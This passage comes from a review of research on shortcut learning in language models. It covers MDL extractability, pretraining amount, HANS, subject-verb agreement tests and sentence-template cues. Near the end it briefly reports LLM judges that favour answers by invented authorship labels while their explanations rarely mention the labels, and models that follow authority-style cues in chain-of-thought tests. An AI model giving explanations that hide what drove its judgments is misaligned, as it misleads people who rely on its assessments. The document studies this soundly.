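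They measured ease of extraction with minimum description length (MDL), a method Voita and Titov introduced for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). A sender and a receiver both have the sentences, but only the sender has the labels, which it transmits in blocks. After each block, both train the same classifier on all the labels so far and use it to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. If the classifier is 99% confident in its prediction, the label takes about 0.01 bits when the prediction is correct and 6.6 when it is wrong. The total is small if the classifier becomes accurate after few examples, so it reflects how easily the classifier learns as well as its final accuracy. The method doesn't require counting the classifier's parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable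 Predictors* (2026) points out that this makes it suitable for fine-tuning, because parameter count is a poor guide to a network's effective complexity.

Lovering and colleagues divided the MDL of the cue by the MDL of the target property. A ratio above 1 means the target property is easier to extract than the cue. They measured evidence as the share of fine-tuning examples that had the cue but not the target property. These conflict examples play the same role as the 5 exceptions in the logistic regression.

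The first experiments used a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, and the researchers varied the target property.

| Target property | MDL of cue (thousand bits) | MDL of target (thousand bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
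| Has the same number twice in a row | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

There were 200,000 labels, so coding each one as a coin flip would have taken 200,000 bits. The last two properties took more than that because classifiers trained on the early blocks made confident mistakes. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the error fell to zero with conflict examples making up just 0.1% of the data. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept using the cue even when conflict examples were a large part of the data. The contrast is clear but coarse, since three of the four ratios are nearly the same.

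In their language experiments, Lovering and colleagues built 20 sets of English sentences from templates and fine-tuned models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target properties were subject-verb agreement, the correct use of words like "ever" that need a negative context, and the correct use of gaps, as in "I know what you recognized". The cues included sentence length, tense, particular words, and whether nouns were singular. In one set, all the grammatical sentences contained a negation, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". The cue and the target property conflicted in sentences like "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", which contains a negation but in the wrong place to allow "ever".

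The ratios varied a lot even for one grammatical rule. In one group of agreement templates, BERT needed 150 bits for the target property, agreement, and only 12 for the cue, a word such as "often" at the start of the sentence. When the cue was agreement with the nearest noun, the target property needed fewer bits than the cue, 113 against 305.

Each training set had 2,000 sentences, of which between 0 and 50% were conflict examples. The table shows rank correlations across the template sets between each MDL measure and the model's F1 on test data, averaged over all the training mixtures. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the sets by the measure gives the same order as ranking them by F1.

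| Model | MDL ratio, cue to target | MDL difference, cue minus target | MDL of target alone | MDL of cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| GloVe with a small network | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The four pretrained models fit the hypothesis fairly well. When the target property was easier to extract than the cue, they tended to learn the right rule even from data with no conflict examples. The logistic regression, by contrast, always relied on a perfect cue, because there the cue was also the stronger signal. T5 is a partial exception, since the difficulty of extracting the target property predicted its scores better on its own than either comparison with the cue did. GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, learned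 only 11 of the 20 tasks and usually needed half the data to be conflict examples, which left little variation to predict.

Lovering and colleagues conclude that if a needed property is not extractable enough after pretraining, fine-tuning may fail to uncover it because the easier cue hides it. They also say they have not shown extractability to be a cause. Researchers could test this by first training a model on a task, such as parsing, that makes the property easier to extract, then checking whether the model's reliance on the property changes.

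Their measure also differs from an ordinary probe, which is trained on a fixed model. They let the whole model change while it learned each feature, so the MDL shows how quickly fine-tuning picks up each feature separately. That makes it less surprising that the MDL predicts which feature fine-tuning picks up when two compete. An ordinary probe may not predict this as well. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the same account to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

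### How much pretraining it takes

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much pretraining a model needs before it relies on a grammatical property rather than a surface cue that fits the data equally well. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion.

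Their test set, MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set), has 20 tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains "the", and every sentence labelled 0 has neither. A model could learn either rule. Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so the model's answers show which rule it learned. The linguistic bias score is the correlation between those answers and the linguistic rule. A model scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. The researchers also used control tasks to check that each model could learn each feature on its own, and left out models that failed.

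Most of the models passed the controls easily, including many with little pretraining. But on the ambiguous tasks, all the models trained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface rule. RoBERTa-base leaned towards the linguistic rule but still used the surface rule much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with conflict examples labelled by the linguistic rule.

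| Words of pretraining | Share of conflict examples at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already mixed at 0% |

More pretraining reduced the number of conflict examples a model needed. On one task, which paired irregular past-tense verbs with title-case spelling, RoBERTa-base needed 10 conflict examples in 10,000, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

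Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent linguistic features early but only much later learns that they matter. The last step in their comparison is less secure than the rest because it rests on a single model, RoBERTa-base. That model was trained on news and web text as well as the encyclopedia articles and books that the smaller models saw, so the kind of text may have mattered as well as the amount. *Mini Minds* (2023) later tested two small models on some of the same tasks and likewise found lower scores on nearly all the ambiguous tasks than on the controls.

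Linguistic features may keep getting easier to extract long after a classifier can read them accurately, which on Lovering's account could explain the delay. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) offers some support, using minimum description length (MDL) to compare RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text. On many tasks, the part of the description length that reflects the difficulty of extraction began to fall once the models were pretrained on enough text. On others it did not, and the paper draws no firm conclusion.

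Pretraining could change which features a model uses after fine-tuning. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed this effect in diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Among the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training finds the one with the lowest total penalty. By their formula, a small weight *z* on feature *d* adds about *z*²/(2√*k_d*) to this penalty. Because *k_d* is usually larger for features that had large weights after pretraining, features that were useful in pretraining add less to the penalty when they are used again. The size of this reduction depends on how large the weights in each layer were before pretraining, and at one extreme there is no reduction. They also found effects of these initial weight settings in image classifiers and in transformers trained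 on modular arithmetic, but they did not test language.

### Larger models and examples in the prompt

When a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, those examples are often ambiguous because there are so few. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on prompts containing 16 labelled texts that fitted two rules equally well. In one prompt, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The label the model then gave a positive restaurant review showed whether it was sorting by sentiment or by topic.

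Both versions of GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length, punctuation and single words. On pairs of sentences, the original tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used the relation in meaning. Neither showed a clear preference when detecting toxic comments. The instruction-trained version's bias usually suits users, but it was hard to override. When Si and colleagues wanted it to use the other feature, it did so in 30.5% of test cases with the ambiguous prompt alone. This rose to 54.7% with a written instruction, 64.3% with an explanation added to every example, and 51.6% when some of the ambiguous examples were replaced with ones that fitted only the intended rule.

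These models are now old, and the more recent evidence is mixed. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies text length as a cue that models can learn from examples in the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) proved in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* that, under their framework, representations formed from a long prompt drift towards smooth patterns, in which related items have similar vectors. This is a kind of simplicity bias that needs no weight updates. However, the proof doesn't show which of two cues a model will use to answer a question, because it concerns the form of the representations.

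Making a model larger does not reliably remove shortcuts learned in fine-tuning. Shaib and colleagues found that the accuracy of instruction-trained OLMo-2 models on reworded prompts rose from 53% at 1 billion parameters to 84% at 13 billion, but only when the sentence template came from the usual subject area. With a template from another area, neither size nor instruction training reduced the models' reliance on syntax.

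*Belief-Sim* (2026) found much weaker shortcuts in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models fine-tuned to predict which groups of people believe misinformation. When the researchers trained only the final classification layer, removing a shortcut cue almost never changed the predicted label. Training all the weights made these changes somewhat more common, and the most sensitive model, a version of Qwen, changed 11% of its answers on one dataset. These low rates could mean that the models had learned something better than shortcuts, or that the removed cues mattered little for the task.

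### What simplicity predicts, and where it fails

Description length also gives simplicity bias a more exact form. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a trained network as if it had found the shortest description of its training labels. A candidate rule costs

*L* + *N* · *D*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a cue-based rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. The cue is cheaper up to 3,000 examples, and the correct rule is cheaper after that. If the cue is perfect in the training data, *D* is zero for both rules and no amount of data produces a switch, just as in the logistic regression.

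The theory also predicts that more data can do harm. A complicated rule that relies on quirks of the training sources may predict the training labels better than the correct rule. Training favours the complicated rule only when there is enough data for its better predictions to outweigh its longer description.

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits. The label depended on the digit's shape. Colour was an easy cue, and a set of small watermarks was a cue that a network could use only by memorising many patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one experiment and from shape to watermarks in the other. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses separate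 features, which describes language poorly because word class, word order and word endings overlap.

It is harder to decide which feature counts as simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so earlier studies used artificial data in which the features were obvious. Human intuition is an unreliable guide, because models don't always use the cue that looks simplest to a person. Most of Warstadt's models ignored sentence length, which looks like one of the simplest cues available, in favour of the linguistic rule, yet they strongly favoured title-case spelling. GPT-3 used sentiment instead of the final punctuation mark. These results are compatible with simplicity relative to what a model has already learned, which MDL measures, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining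 works by making complex rules simpler in this sense.

Both Marty and Lovering measure a feature's simplicity by training a network on it and recording how quickly the network learns. This lets them predict which of two competing features a network will rely on, but it doesn't explain why one is easier to learn. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how models develop during training, raises an alternative explanation. Language models learn word frequencies very early, and then which word tends to follow which. They may learn these patterns first because they are frequent, and since frequent patterns also tend to be simple, this can look like a preference for simplicity. A simple but rare cue could distinguish the two explanations, because a model that favours frequent patterns would be slower to learn it.

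Measures of how easily a network learns a cue can also reflect how reliably the cue predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability rose when a cue agreed with the label more often. On a set of bird photographs, the measure also failed to identify a shortcut that the network learned later than another shortcut.

Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that found it in untrained networks with random weights, which would mean it comes from the network's design. Gradient descent clearly contributes in the logistic regression, where both weights start at zero, and longer training also helps there. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that in some two-layer networks the last stage of training, as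 the error approaches zero, can make the bias extreme, meaning that a few neurons come to determine the output. The paper suggests that such networks may be harder to fine-tune for new tasks.

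## Behavioural tests that separate the cue from the property

Training favours easy cues, and a behavioural test tries to identify which ones a particular model uses from its answers rather than its weights or representations. The researcher picks a suspected cue and writes conflict examples, in which the cue and the target property lead to different answers. The researcher then compares the model's answers on these with its answers on matching items in which the two agree. The MSGS tasks worked this way, as do most tests of shortcuts in grammar.

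A model choosing between "is" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinets" can get the right answer from either the subject or the nearest noun, because both are plural. After "the keys to the cabinet", only the subject calls for "are". The two phrases differ by one letter, so if a model gets the first right and the second wrong, neither sentence length nor sentence structure can explain the difference. A careful test also includes "the key to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinets". A model that relies on the nearest noun gets both phrases right when the two nouns match in number and both wrong when they differ, while a model that always prefers plural verbs gets one right in each case.

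For a task with two possible answers, a little algebra turns the scores into rough estimates of reliance. Suppose a model follows the property on a share *p* of the items, follows the cue on a share *q*, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy on agreeing items (*A*) and on conflict items (*C*) is then

*A* = *p* + *q* + (1 − *p* − *q*)/2 and *C* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)/2,

so *q* = *A* − *C* and *p* = *A* + *C* − 1. A model that scores 95% on agreeing items and 16% on conflict items would be following the cue about 79% of the time and the property about 11%. The average of the two scores is much less useful. A model that always follows the cue averages 50%, and so does one that always guesses.

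Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data and reverse it in the test. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, inserted the word "honestly" into 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of restaurant and shop reviews with one, two, three, four and five stars respectively. BERT fine-tuned on these reviews predicted the star rating correctly 63% of the time when the test reviews had the same pattern and 36% when the pattern was reversed. On short comments labelled with emotions, reversing the planted pattern lowered accuracy from 91% to 20%. Subtler cues also had an effect. When the training data paired praise for a beer's smell with praise for its feel in the mouth, BERT scored 22 points lower on test reviews that reversed the pairing. These experiments show what a model will learn when a cue is planted, but researchers using this method still have to guess which cues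 a model has learned from ordinary data.

### Distractor nouns in subject-verb agreement

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, applied the conflict design to subject-verb agreement in real sentences. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. They trained a small LSTM on Wikipedia sentences, cut off just before a present-tense verb, to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. For comparison, they trained other networks on the nouns alone.

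| Test sentences | Error rate, full sentence | Error rate, nouns only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83% | 4.2–4.5% |
| Last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject | 5.4–6.5% | 40–46% |
| Four such distractor nouns | 17.6% | Up to 84% |

The top row shows why ordinary test data are uninformative here. A network that has no access to verbs, prepositions or any other sign of sentence structure still gets about 95% of cases right, because most subjects stand close to their verbs. The two kinds of network perform differently when distractors come between the subject and the verb. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would get every sentence in the second row wrong. The full LSTM got at most 6.5% wrong, so it wasn't using that rule.

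When a relative clause contained one distractor, the network's error rate was 9.9% if a word like "that" introduced the clause and 25% if nothing did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". Linzen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a fair amount of syntax but relied too heavily on function words to identify it. Whether that is a shortcut is debatable, since function words do mark the edges of clauses.

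They got much worse results from language models, which are trained only to predict the next word. Their own language model made eight times as many errors as the network trained to predict verb number. A Google model with about a billion parameters, the state of the art at the time, was wrong in 28.5% of sentences with a single distractor. They concluded that next-word prediction was not enough for learning agreement.

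That conclusion changed in 2018, when Gulordava and colleagues showed that LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction could reach high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, as *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) recounts. Research on newer models mostly examines where the remaining errors occur. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models handle simple agreement well but struggle with some of the complex structures that people also find hard. This unevenness leads the paper to suggest that models may use several narrower patterns instead of one general rule. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) compared several models, including Google's Gemma 3, with human readers. For distractors near a relative clause, most of the models reproduced the classic human error, in which a wrong verb form seems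 less wrong if a nearby noun matches it. They also produced many effects that the theory of human errors doesn't predict.

### Shared words in inference

In natural language inference, the suspected cue is overlap between the two sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) proposed that models trained on MNLI use three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before. Under the lexical overlap rule, a model judges that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there. The subsequence rule requires the second sentence to be an unbroken stretch of the first, and the constituent rule requires it to be a complete phrase or clause in the first.

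| Rule | A pair on which it fails | MNLI examples that support it | MNLI examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The counts explain why a model might adopt these rules. Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the overlap rule. About half of them have a negation in the first sentence only, so a model can handle them by adding a rule about "not".

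Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs built from templates. Every pair fits one of the rules, but the second sentence follows from the first in only half of them. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, so that a model couldn't reject "The doctor paid the actor" as an unlikely event. They also used only verbs that MNLI contains at least 50 times in the relevant constructions.

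BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI items but did very poorly on the conflict half of HANS, where the shortcut rules give the wrong answer. Three older models scored between 1% and 11% on that half. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowd workers got 75% of the agreeing items and 77% of the conflict items right, so the rules probably didn't cause their mistakes. Linguists averaged 97%.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prompted later models with samples from HANS, without fine-tuning them. The table shows the models' accuracy on agreeing items, then on conflict items.

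| Model | Ordinary MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned (2019) | 84% | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76% | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 58% | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, three examples in the prompt | 58% | 100 / 4 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, three examples in the prompt | 36% | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

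GPT-4 handled lexical overlap well but lost 22 points on the subsequence conflict items. LLaMA-2 70B did much worse when the prompt included three solved MNLI examples. LLaMA-2 7B, given the same kind of prompt, got 75% of the overlap conflict items right, so greater size did not prevent the drop. When the 70B model was asked to reason step by step before answering, with no examples, its overlap scores were 74% and 70%. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 on constituent items but hurt it on subsequence items.

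ChatGLM3-6B, in the bottom row, almost certainly isn't relying on overlap, although its scores look like the purest case of it. The three rules always give the answer "follows" on HANS, so a model that gives that answer to every item gets the same scores as one that checks for overlap. The MNLI sample has three labels in equal numbers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 33%, and ChatGLM3-6B scored 36%. LLaMA-2 70B scored 58% with the same kind of prompt, so its behaviour on HANS can't come from a blanket preference for one answer. The MNLI score is needed for this comparison because HANS has no items where the rules give the opposite answer, which would settle the question within the test.

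These models are all outdated, but a small recent one still does badly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 52.3% on HANS overall. That figure is hard to interpret because the model could have been guessing, or following overlap nearly every time.

### Invented words

A model can also pass a conflict test by memorizing how particular words behave. If "the keys are" appeared often in its training data, it may get "the keys to the cabinet are" right without using a general plural feature. Invented words remove this possibility. Psychologists have used them since the 1950s, when Jean Berko showed that children told about one "wug" could form the plural "wugs".

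*Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2024) applies this kind of test to French gender. Every French noun is masculine or feminine, usually for reasons unrelated to its meaning, and its articles, adjectives and participles have to match. The researchers trained an LSTM and a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. They then created 20 new nouns, each by averaging the vectors of two real nouns with similar meanings but opposite genders, such as *bague* ("ring", feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine).

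Each new noun appeared in one to ten learning sentences that revealed its gender through only one kind of agreement, such as the article *le* or *la*. The model received one training update, which could change only its word vectors. The test used a different kind of agreement, such as the choice between *vert* and *verte* ("green"). A model that had only learned to put *la* before the new noun would be no better at choosing the adjective.

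After a single sentence with an article, the LSTM chose the right adjective 96.5% of the time for nouns introduced as masculine and 82.4% for nouns introduced as feminine. The transformer learned more slowly at the settings used. After five sentences with articles, it averaged 98.0% for masculine nouns and 88.6% for feminine ones across the tests. The feminine scores are more informative, because a model that always chose the masculine form would score 100% on masculine nouns and 0% on feminine ones. Both models had some bias towards the masculine, even with familiar nouns, but not enough to explain the results. When the learning sentence used an adjective and the test used a relative pronoun (*lequel* or *laquelle*), the LSTM's scores were nearly equal, at 94.9% for masculine nouns and 94.3% for feminine ones.

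Sukumaran and colleagues are fairly cautious about calling this an abstract category of gender. Training noticeably changed the transformer's vector for *le* even when *le* was not in the learning sentences. They suggest that the transformer may group nouns, articles and adjectives by which ones tend to occur together, rather than treating gender as a property of the noun. Each new noun also inherited a good deal from two real ones, so the models were not learning it from scratch. Twenty-five French speakers who did a similar task made more errors than the models and also favoured the masculine, so imperfect scores don't show that a learner lacks the category.

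Distractor nouns and made-up words work well together in one test. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) built 2,800 pairs of English sentences with zero to three distractor nouns between subject and verb, then replaced the subjects with "wug" and "wugs". A model can't pass by matching the verb to the last noun or by recalling which verbs usually follow the subject.

### Sentence templates and subject areas

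Shaib and colleagues used the conflict design in their OLMo-2 experiment on sentence templates. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a collection of Wikipedia facts. Each pair belonged to one of 17 relations, such as country, occupation or genre, in four areas: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had its own sequence of word classes, filled with vague wording so that the words would not reveal the area. The models learned to supply the second member of each pair.

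They then tested each relation with five variants of its prompt. For the country relation, the words between "Paris" and "France" were as follows.

| Variant | Wording | Keeps the word classes? | Keeps the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | Yes | Yes |
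| Antonym | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | No | Yes |

To create the conflict, the researchers put a pair into a template that belonged to another relation. For example, Paris and France might appear in the template for genre, where the correct answer is still France. The table gives the instruction-trained models' accuracy with a pair's own template and with a template from another area.

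| Model | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.13 / 0.24 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

With the exact wording, changing the template lowered the score by more than 40 points at every model size, with or without instruction training. Some feature of the sentence around the pair, other than its meaning, therefore affects the answer.

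The high antonym scores show that the models paid little attention to whether the sentence affirmed or denied a link, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. To "lack a superficial detachment" is arguably to be attached, so the example above doesn't clearly reverse the meaning. The training sentences also never denied anything, so the models had no reason to learn that a denial should change the answer. Shaib and colleagues point out that the 13-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy on antonyms than on synonyms when the template changed, and suggest that it may rely more on syntax when the meaning is unclear. However, a smaller loss would more naturally mean that it relied less on the template.

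The disfluent prompts test most directly whether word classes alone are the cue, because they keep the sequence of classes and replace nearly all the words. Accuracy was low, and it was no higher with a pair's own template than with one from another area. If the sequence of word classes were enough, the pair's own template should have helped. In the country example, the synonym and antonym prompts both keep a frame of function words, roughly "is ... to ... a ...", while the disfluent prompt keeps only "to". The models may therefore have learned a familiar frame of function words, or a mixture of frame and word classes. A prompt with sensible content words and different function words, all in the same classes, would help distinguish these explanations.

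Vocabulary also seems to matter. Paraphrases avoid the trained template, but the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on them fell from 0.84 to 0.50 when they came from another area.

Memorised pairs, such as Paris with France, are another possible explanation for the high scores. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| What the model learned | Exact and synonym, own template | Antonym and disfluent, own template | Exact and synonym, another area's template |
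|---|---|---|---|
| The task | High | Low | High |
| Pairs of names | High | High | High |
| Words linked to an area | High | Low | Low |
| Word-class sequences linked to an area | High | High | Low |
| Result for OLMo-2 13B | High | High on antonym, low on disfluent | 0.40–0.42 |

Memorised pairs can't explain the last column, but they may explain why the scores there are not closer to zero. OLMo-2 had presumably also learned before fine-tuning that Paris is in France.

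Evidence from models that other companies had already trained is much weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested sentiment classification using instruction templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks. With synonym prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 in familiar templates and 0.36 in unfamiliar ones. But they had no record of which templates the model had trained on, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and unfamiliar if it had failed. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a near-copy of it, so accuracy would have dropped somewhat even without any shortcut. They call the results for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick speculative for a separate reason, that nobody outside the companies can confirm that either model trained on FlanV2. Llama-4-Maverick's inference scores barely differed between familiar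 and unfamiliar templates, which they interpret as a sign of memorised pairs.

### Recent large models

Large models now read ordinary sentences so well that testers need harder ones. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses nested clauses, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with up to six levels of nesting. Half of the sentences describe likely events, and the other half describe unlikely ones, such as a bicycle whistling or a mailman prescribing medicine. Because knowledge of the world helps only with the likely sentences and is misleading for the others, a difference in accuracy suggests that a model is using that knowledge in place of the syntax. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on simple questions about who did what, first for likely sentences and then for unlikely ones.

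| Levels of nesting | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 / 95 | 100 / 99 |
| 3 | 84 / 67 | 98 / 93 |
| 6 | 81 / 43 | 95 / 92 |

The shortcut appears as the syntax gets harder, and reasoning almost removes it. On questions of medium difficulty, though, Claude showed no gap between likely and unlikely sentences at six levels when it answered directly (56 and 57%), but a 13-point gap when it reasoned first, because reasoning helped more with the likely sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's models also gained more from reasoning on likely sentences. The effect reversed on questions about what followed from a character's involvement, where the models did slightly better on unlikely sentences.

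These pairs match in syntax but not in vocabulary. Madhusudan and colleagues accept that their method changes word associations along with plausibility, and argue that the two can't be separated. But the unlikely sentences also contain rare verbs such as "echolocated", and a model might do worse on these simply because they are uncommon.

Logic puzzles can also set believability against validity, since a valid argument can have an unbelievable conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. Two small Llama models' answers matched believability more often than validity.

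Cues about who wrote an answer can still sway the language models that companies and researchers use to grade other models' output. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad (2026) attached invented labels to the material that six such judges assessed. The labels claimed, for example, that an expert, an ordinary person or a language model had written an answer, or that the answer was new or old. The judges favoured experts over other people, people over language models, and new answers over old ones. Their written explanations rarely mentioned the labels. This is a very clean behavioural test because only the label changes. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which are several generations old.

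Models can learn shortcuts when choosing which tool to use. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on factual questions, which need a web search, and maths problems, which need code. It added a label suggesting web search to the factual questions. When the same label appeared on maths problems, unnecessary searches rose by about 20 points on one test set and 39 on another. A code-like label added to the maths problems in training had almost no effect on factual questions, although the training data was equally imbalanced.

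The newest models in these tests did fairly well. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and deepseek-v4-flash, on 50 arithmetic problems each, with prompts that appealed to an authority, other people's opinions, or the convenience of a shortcut. GLM-5.3 took the shortcut 5 times and deepseek-v4-flash never did. With so few problems, GLM-5.3's true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. In all five cases the cue pointed to the correct answer, so a test that scored only accuracy would have missed them.

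Large models seem to avoid the cruder shortcuts that made BERT fail, at least on short, ordinary sentences. They are still susceptible to cues when the syntax is very hard, when the cue concerns the source of a text, or when fine-tuning makes a cue reliable. It is less clear whether the best models of late 2026 have the same weaknesses, because most of these experiments used smaller or older models.

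### Other explanations for a pass or a failure

A conflict test can find only the cues that its designer thought of. A model that passes HANS has avoided three rules about overlap but may depend on another that nobody has identified. Automated searches cover more cues but also have limits. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that a search for single words can't capture a cue such as the ratio between the lengths of the two sentences, or "always" in one and "never" in the other.

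A failure can also have more than one explanation. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) examined pairs of good and bad sentences on which a language model's errors persisted through training. For agreement with a distractor in a relative clause, it attributes the errors to the frequency of neighbouring word pairs, because the bad sentence contains a neighbouring noun and verb that go together. A model that follows common word pairs makes the same mistakes as one that copies the number of the nearest noun. Invented distractor nouns would separate the two cues. In other sets, the test was at fault because the good and bad sentences used different verbs for no grammatical reason, and some of the supposedly bad sentences were acceptable on another reading.

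Even a well-supported diagnosis can depend on the training run. Ravuru and Srivastava report that ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 9.5%, with a spread of nearly 10 points either way, on the HANS items where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues reported 16% on these items. BERT's score there varied by sentence type, from 39% on sentences with "and" to 0% when the subject and object were swapped.

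That 0% is hard to explain as an inability to tell subjects from objects, because other tests had shown that BERT was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires that ability. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training data more than the network. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, BERT's accuracy rose to essentially 100% on all parts of HANS. It did less well when they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, and when they left out passives, it got every passive pair wrong. They concluded that BERT most likely already had the information about subjects and objects, but that MNLI had not taught it how to apply that information to inference. The answers alone can't confirm this, since a model that lacks the information makes the same mistakes as one that has it but doesn't use it.

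## When the probe takes the shortcut and the model does not

Researchers use probes to find out whether a model such as BERT contains information that its answers don't reveal, for example about subjects and objects. They train the probe on word vectors from one layer, each paired with an annotator's label, and score it on new sentences.

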